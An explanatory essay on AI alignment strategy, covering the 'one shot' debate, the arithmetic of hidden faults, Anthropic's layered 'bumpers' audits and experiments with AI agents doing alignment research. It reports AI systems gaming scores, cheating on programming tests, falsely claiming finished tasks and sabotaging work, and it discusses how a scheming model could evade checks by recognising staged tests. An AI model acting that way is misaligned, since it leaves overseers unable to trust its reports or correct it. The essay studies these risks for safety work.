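Clara Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *More Was Possible*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in September 2025. She takes the risk from superintelligence seriously but rejects the book's claim that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." She thinks the claim depends on AI jumping suddenly from below human ability to far above it, and that the book hardly defends this assumption.

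Collier expects that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, future systems will resemble present ones closely enough for current research to be useful. People would then have more than one chance. She points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the levels of a "village idiot" and Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that having only one attempt has nothing to do with how fast AI progresses. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth, detected too late for people to try deflecting it twice. Experience with earlier spacecraft would help, but people would still have only one attempt. Similarly, a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed would teach people something, but wouldn't give them experience with systems that could succeed.

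Harms agrees that a long, slow period of adjustment would help. He thinks current research is probably not enough, though not useless. He also points out that continuous progress can be fast. The forecast *AI 2027* extended existing trends and still ended in an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

Collier and Harms disagree partly because Collier counts chances to learn, while Harms counts attempts at the final task. Harms is right that no amount of practice makes the final task repeatable. But a deflection mission's chance of success would depend heavily on how closely earlier flights resembled it, which is Collier's main point. AI progress so far has been fairly smooth, which supports Collier on continuity. It has also been very fast, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, which supports Harms's view that there may be little time to use that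 continuity.

How closely practice has to match reality also depends on how exact the result must be. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith notes that adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person can fool image classifiers, yet the classifiers are reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike their training data. AI systems with strange motives might similarly be good enough. He is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on.

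### A problem only as hard as the steam engine

Some AI researchers rank how hard alignment might be by comparing it with past feats of engineering, with the steam engine near the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has said that alignment would be about as hard as the steam engine if developers only had to train away faults that are easy to see in a model's behaviour, and he doesn't expect them to fail in that case.

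One essayist disagrees. In 1769 the French inventor Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which steam pumps had never needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. The essayist asks readers to imagine that any mistake would kill them and that they had to build the vehicle in 1765, knowing about pumps but not about brakes.

This could happen with AI in two ways. A developer might align one model and then find that its methods fail on the next. It could have fixed them with a little more work if the new model had not already escaped. Or a developer might know what to do and skip it to stay ahead of a competitor. The essayist puts the chance of extinction at roughly 10% even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence.

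That figure is only a guess, but the argument shows a weakness in Wentworth's reasoning. He assumes that people will probably survive if trial and error can solve the problem. But the difficulty of a problem, the number of attempts people get and whether they make the effort are separate matters. American engineers and lawmakers took almost a century to agree on a common boiler code, although they could try again after every explosion.

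### What hidden faults do to repeated correction

A simple formula shows why the objection doesn't depend on researchers being bad at fixing things. Suppose that a share h of a system's faults stays hidden until the first critical try. Suppose also that each round of testing and correction leaves a fraction r of the visible faults. After n rounds, the share of the original faults that remains is

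h + (1 − h)rⁿ

If 5% of the faults are hidden and each round removes half of the visible ones, ten rounds leave 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.051, of the original faults. The table compares this with a system in which 1% of the faults are hidden.

| Rounds of correction | Faults remaining if 5% are hidden | Faults remaining if 1% are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 4.1% |
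| 10 | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 5.0% | 1.0% |

The first few rounds help a lot, but after the tenth, another ten remove only about a tenth of a percentage point. Better repairs hardly help either. If every round removed three quarters of the visible faults instead of half, ten rounds would still leave 5.0%.

The result is worse if some repairs only hide faults. Suppose a tenth of the faults that stop appearing in tests each round are still there. Ten rounds then leave about 14.6% of the faults, even though the tests show almost the same improvement as before.

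These numbers are invented, and the formula treats every fault as equally serious. Nobody can measure h for a real model, because that would mean counting faults that nobody has found. But the formula does show that once developers have removed most of the visible faults, they gain little from more rounds of correction and much more from tools that make hidden faults visible.

Researchers have several such tools. They can examine a model's internal workings (interpretability), stage opportunities for it to misbehave, or deliberately train a small model to have a suspected fault and study how the fault develops. The 2018 re-tests of defences against adversarial examples served the same purpose.

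Yudkowsky accepts that producing dangerous faults early could help. But researchers would have to foresee every important fault, produce it in a weaker system, and find a solution that still worked on the stronger one. He thinks this would be hard, and he is probably right, though each hidden fault researchers find improves the odds even if they miss others.

### Several ways of catching a misaligned model

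Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed relying on many checks at once. He calls them bumpers, after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes how developers would train a model and then audit it in several ways, including interpretability and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would release the model once the warnings stopped, and keep monitoring it.

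Anthropic gave a small example from its own work. While training Claude 3.7, it found in tests that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and it partly corrected this by changing the training.

Bowman thinks that about half a dozen good checks should be enough for early systems roughly as capable as human experts. To evade them all, a model would have to plan something harmful without leaving signs in its written reasoning or in the parts of its internal workings that people can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities to do harm from staged ones.

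Using several checks helps much less if they are not independent. In another invented example, if each of six checks misses half of all misaligned models, and their misses are unrelated, 0.5⁶ of those models, or about 1.6%, get past all six. But if one misaligned model in ten can evade every check, perhaps because it recognises tests, the share that gets through is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.016, or about 11%. Adding more checks of the same kind would hardly reduce that share, because the one in ten would evade those too.

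As evidence that developers can detect misalignment, Bowman says there had been essentially no natural cases that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is encouraging, but weaker than it sounds, because developers wouldn't know about a misaligned model that had evaded every check.

He also acknowledges that each time developers correct a model and test it again, they risk selecting one that passes without being safe. He thinks developers with excellent and varied checks might repeat the process thousands of times before this became a serious problem, but that with only two or three checks, a few repetitions could be too many.

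Bowman wants researchers to test the checks by building a deliberately misaligned model and trying to get it past all of them. If they succeed, the checks need work, but developers learn less if they fail, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Bowman doesn't expect this approach to work on systems far more capable than people. He hopes that by then the early systems will be doing much of the safety research.

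### Experiments with AI safety researchers

Every leading AI company plans to use AI to make AI safe, according to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80,000 Hours, 2026). Two experiments from 2026 give an idea of how well this works so far.

The first is about how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers let a weak model teach a stronger one and measured how much of the stronger model's potential it reached:

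performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a result of 0.97 means the student reached 79.4%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two people spent seven days adjusting existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, trying their own ideas and sharing what they found. They scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and partly on programming (0.47).

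The success was limited to small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The AIs doing the research also tried to game the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher model and had the student model choose that answer. People caught these attempts and disqualified them.

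In the second experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave teams of five AI agents one measurable fault at a time, such as sycophancy, deception or compliance with jailbreaks. The agents invented training methods to reduce the fault in small models, and a separate program scored the results. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

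Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers for seven of the faults. The best AI method did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The AI score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was probably luck. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to get a higher score by chance.

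The methods also made the trained models worse at following detailed instructions. Scores fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check for lost ability was too coarse to reject drops of that size.

A model helped to align a slightly more capable one, which is perhaps the most relevant result for transformative AI. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. The early version's score on an alignment audit rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues optimised directly for that audit, so the score may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved in general.

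AI agents that do research make each round of correction cheaper and more effective, but they don't yet do much about hidden faults. Chen and colleagues say that the agents have nothing to work towards if nobody has a test for a fault, and that some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Anthropic expects that the main shortage in alignment research may soon be of good ways to judge results rather than of ideas.

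### When people could trust the work

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that people don't have to align superintelligence by themselves. They need to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research about as well as the best human experts, and then use them to go further. He sets three conditions:

- People can judge the research well enough, including work that they can't test by experiment.
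- The AI systems are not scheming, meaning that they are not secretly working against people to gain power, or else people can get safe work from them anyway.
- Developers provide enough time, data, computing power and staff.

Some kinds of research are harder to judge than others. The easiest to judge is work where success means improving a number. Experimental science takes more interpretation, but people have a good record of settling disputes by running further experiments. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual work, such as choosing an overall strategy, where people can only think and argue. He hopes to automate the experimental work first and then use that automated work to improve how the rest is judged.

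Scheming would make all of this harder, because AIs doing the research could sabotage it or hold back their best ideas. Carlsmith thought in April 2025 that the models of the time were probably not scheming, and that the first systems able to do this research might not be either. In a later Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also engaged in sabotage, which is a reason to check each new model for scheming. Carlsmith says that getting research from systems known to be scheming should scare people, and that they should do it only temporarily, if at all.

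Geoffrey Irving and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (Bowkis et al.) think the plan could fail even if no AI system is scheming. They worry about mistakes in research that people can't judge reliably. If developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. The systems may also make mistakes that no person would, or use arguments that people can't follow.

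Even correct research can lead to the wrong conclusion. If ten papers each give some evidence that the next model is safe, but all depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one, however convincing they look. Bowman's checks have the same problem, and it could be worse for the papers if copies of one model wrote them all.

Current models already give some cause for concern. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of cases. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to become harder to catch as the work gets more difficult.

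Both sides want more experiments and better ways for people to supervise AI, but they disagree about how much experiments can settle. Carlsmith compares much of alignment research to biology or physics, where humans have a good record. Bowkis and colleagues reply that researchers can test only substitutes for what they care about, such as a model's honesty in a staged situation. Somebody still has to judge what the result means for a system that could do great damage. Later work usually exposes a wrong judgement in physics, but in alignment the correction might come after the system has taken over.

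That reply seems strong where researchers cannot safely test the decisive behaviour. It is weaker for the many faults that they can produce and measure in current models, as Chen and colleagues did. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving AI systems that do research problems that people have already solved but whose solutions are not in the models' training data. People could then measure how often the AI's judgement was right before relying on it for open problems.

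### Whether there would be time

Cotra thinks the plan is less circular than it sounds. She told 80,000 Hours that people have often used a technology to deal with problems it created, as when police forces began using cars and computers. She is fairly optimistic that early AI systems could help control and align the next generation, which could then help with the one after. She also wants to use AI to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and to help people and governments reach agreement.

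But she expects only about a year between AI automating its own development and the arrival of superintelligence that people can't control. In that time, companies would have to move a lot of AI labour from improving AI to making it safe. Competition might stop them, and when the interview came out in February 2026, none had committed to moving a specific share. The AI systems might also be very good at improving AI but poor at safety research, which would leave people with a warning but no useful help from AI.

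Some preparations would take too long even with help from capable AI systems. Cotra wants governments and companies to start early on stockpiling protective equipment, building vaccine factories, and winning public support for an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. She also wants developers to go through the most dangerous period in stages, finishing the safety work for each level of ability before moving to the next. Carlsmith likewise thinks even successful AI researchers would need more time than they are likely to have in a race between developers.
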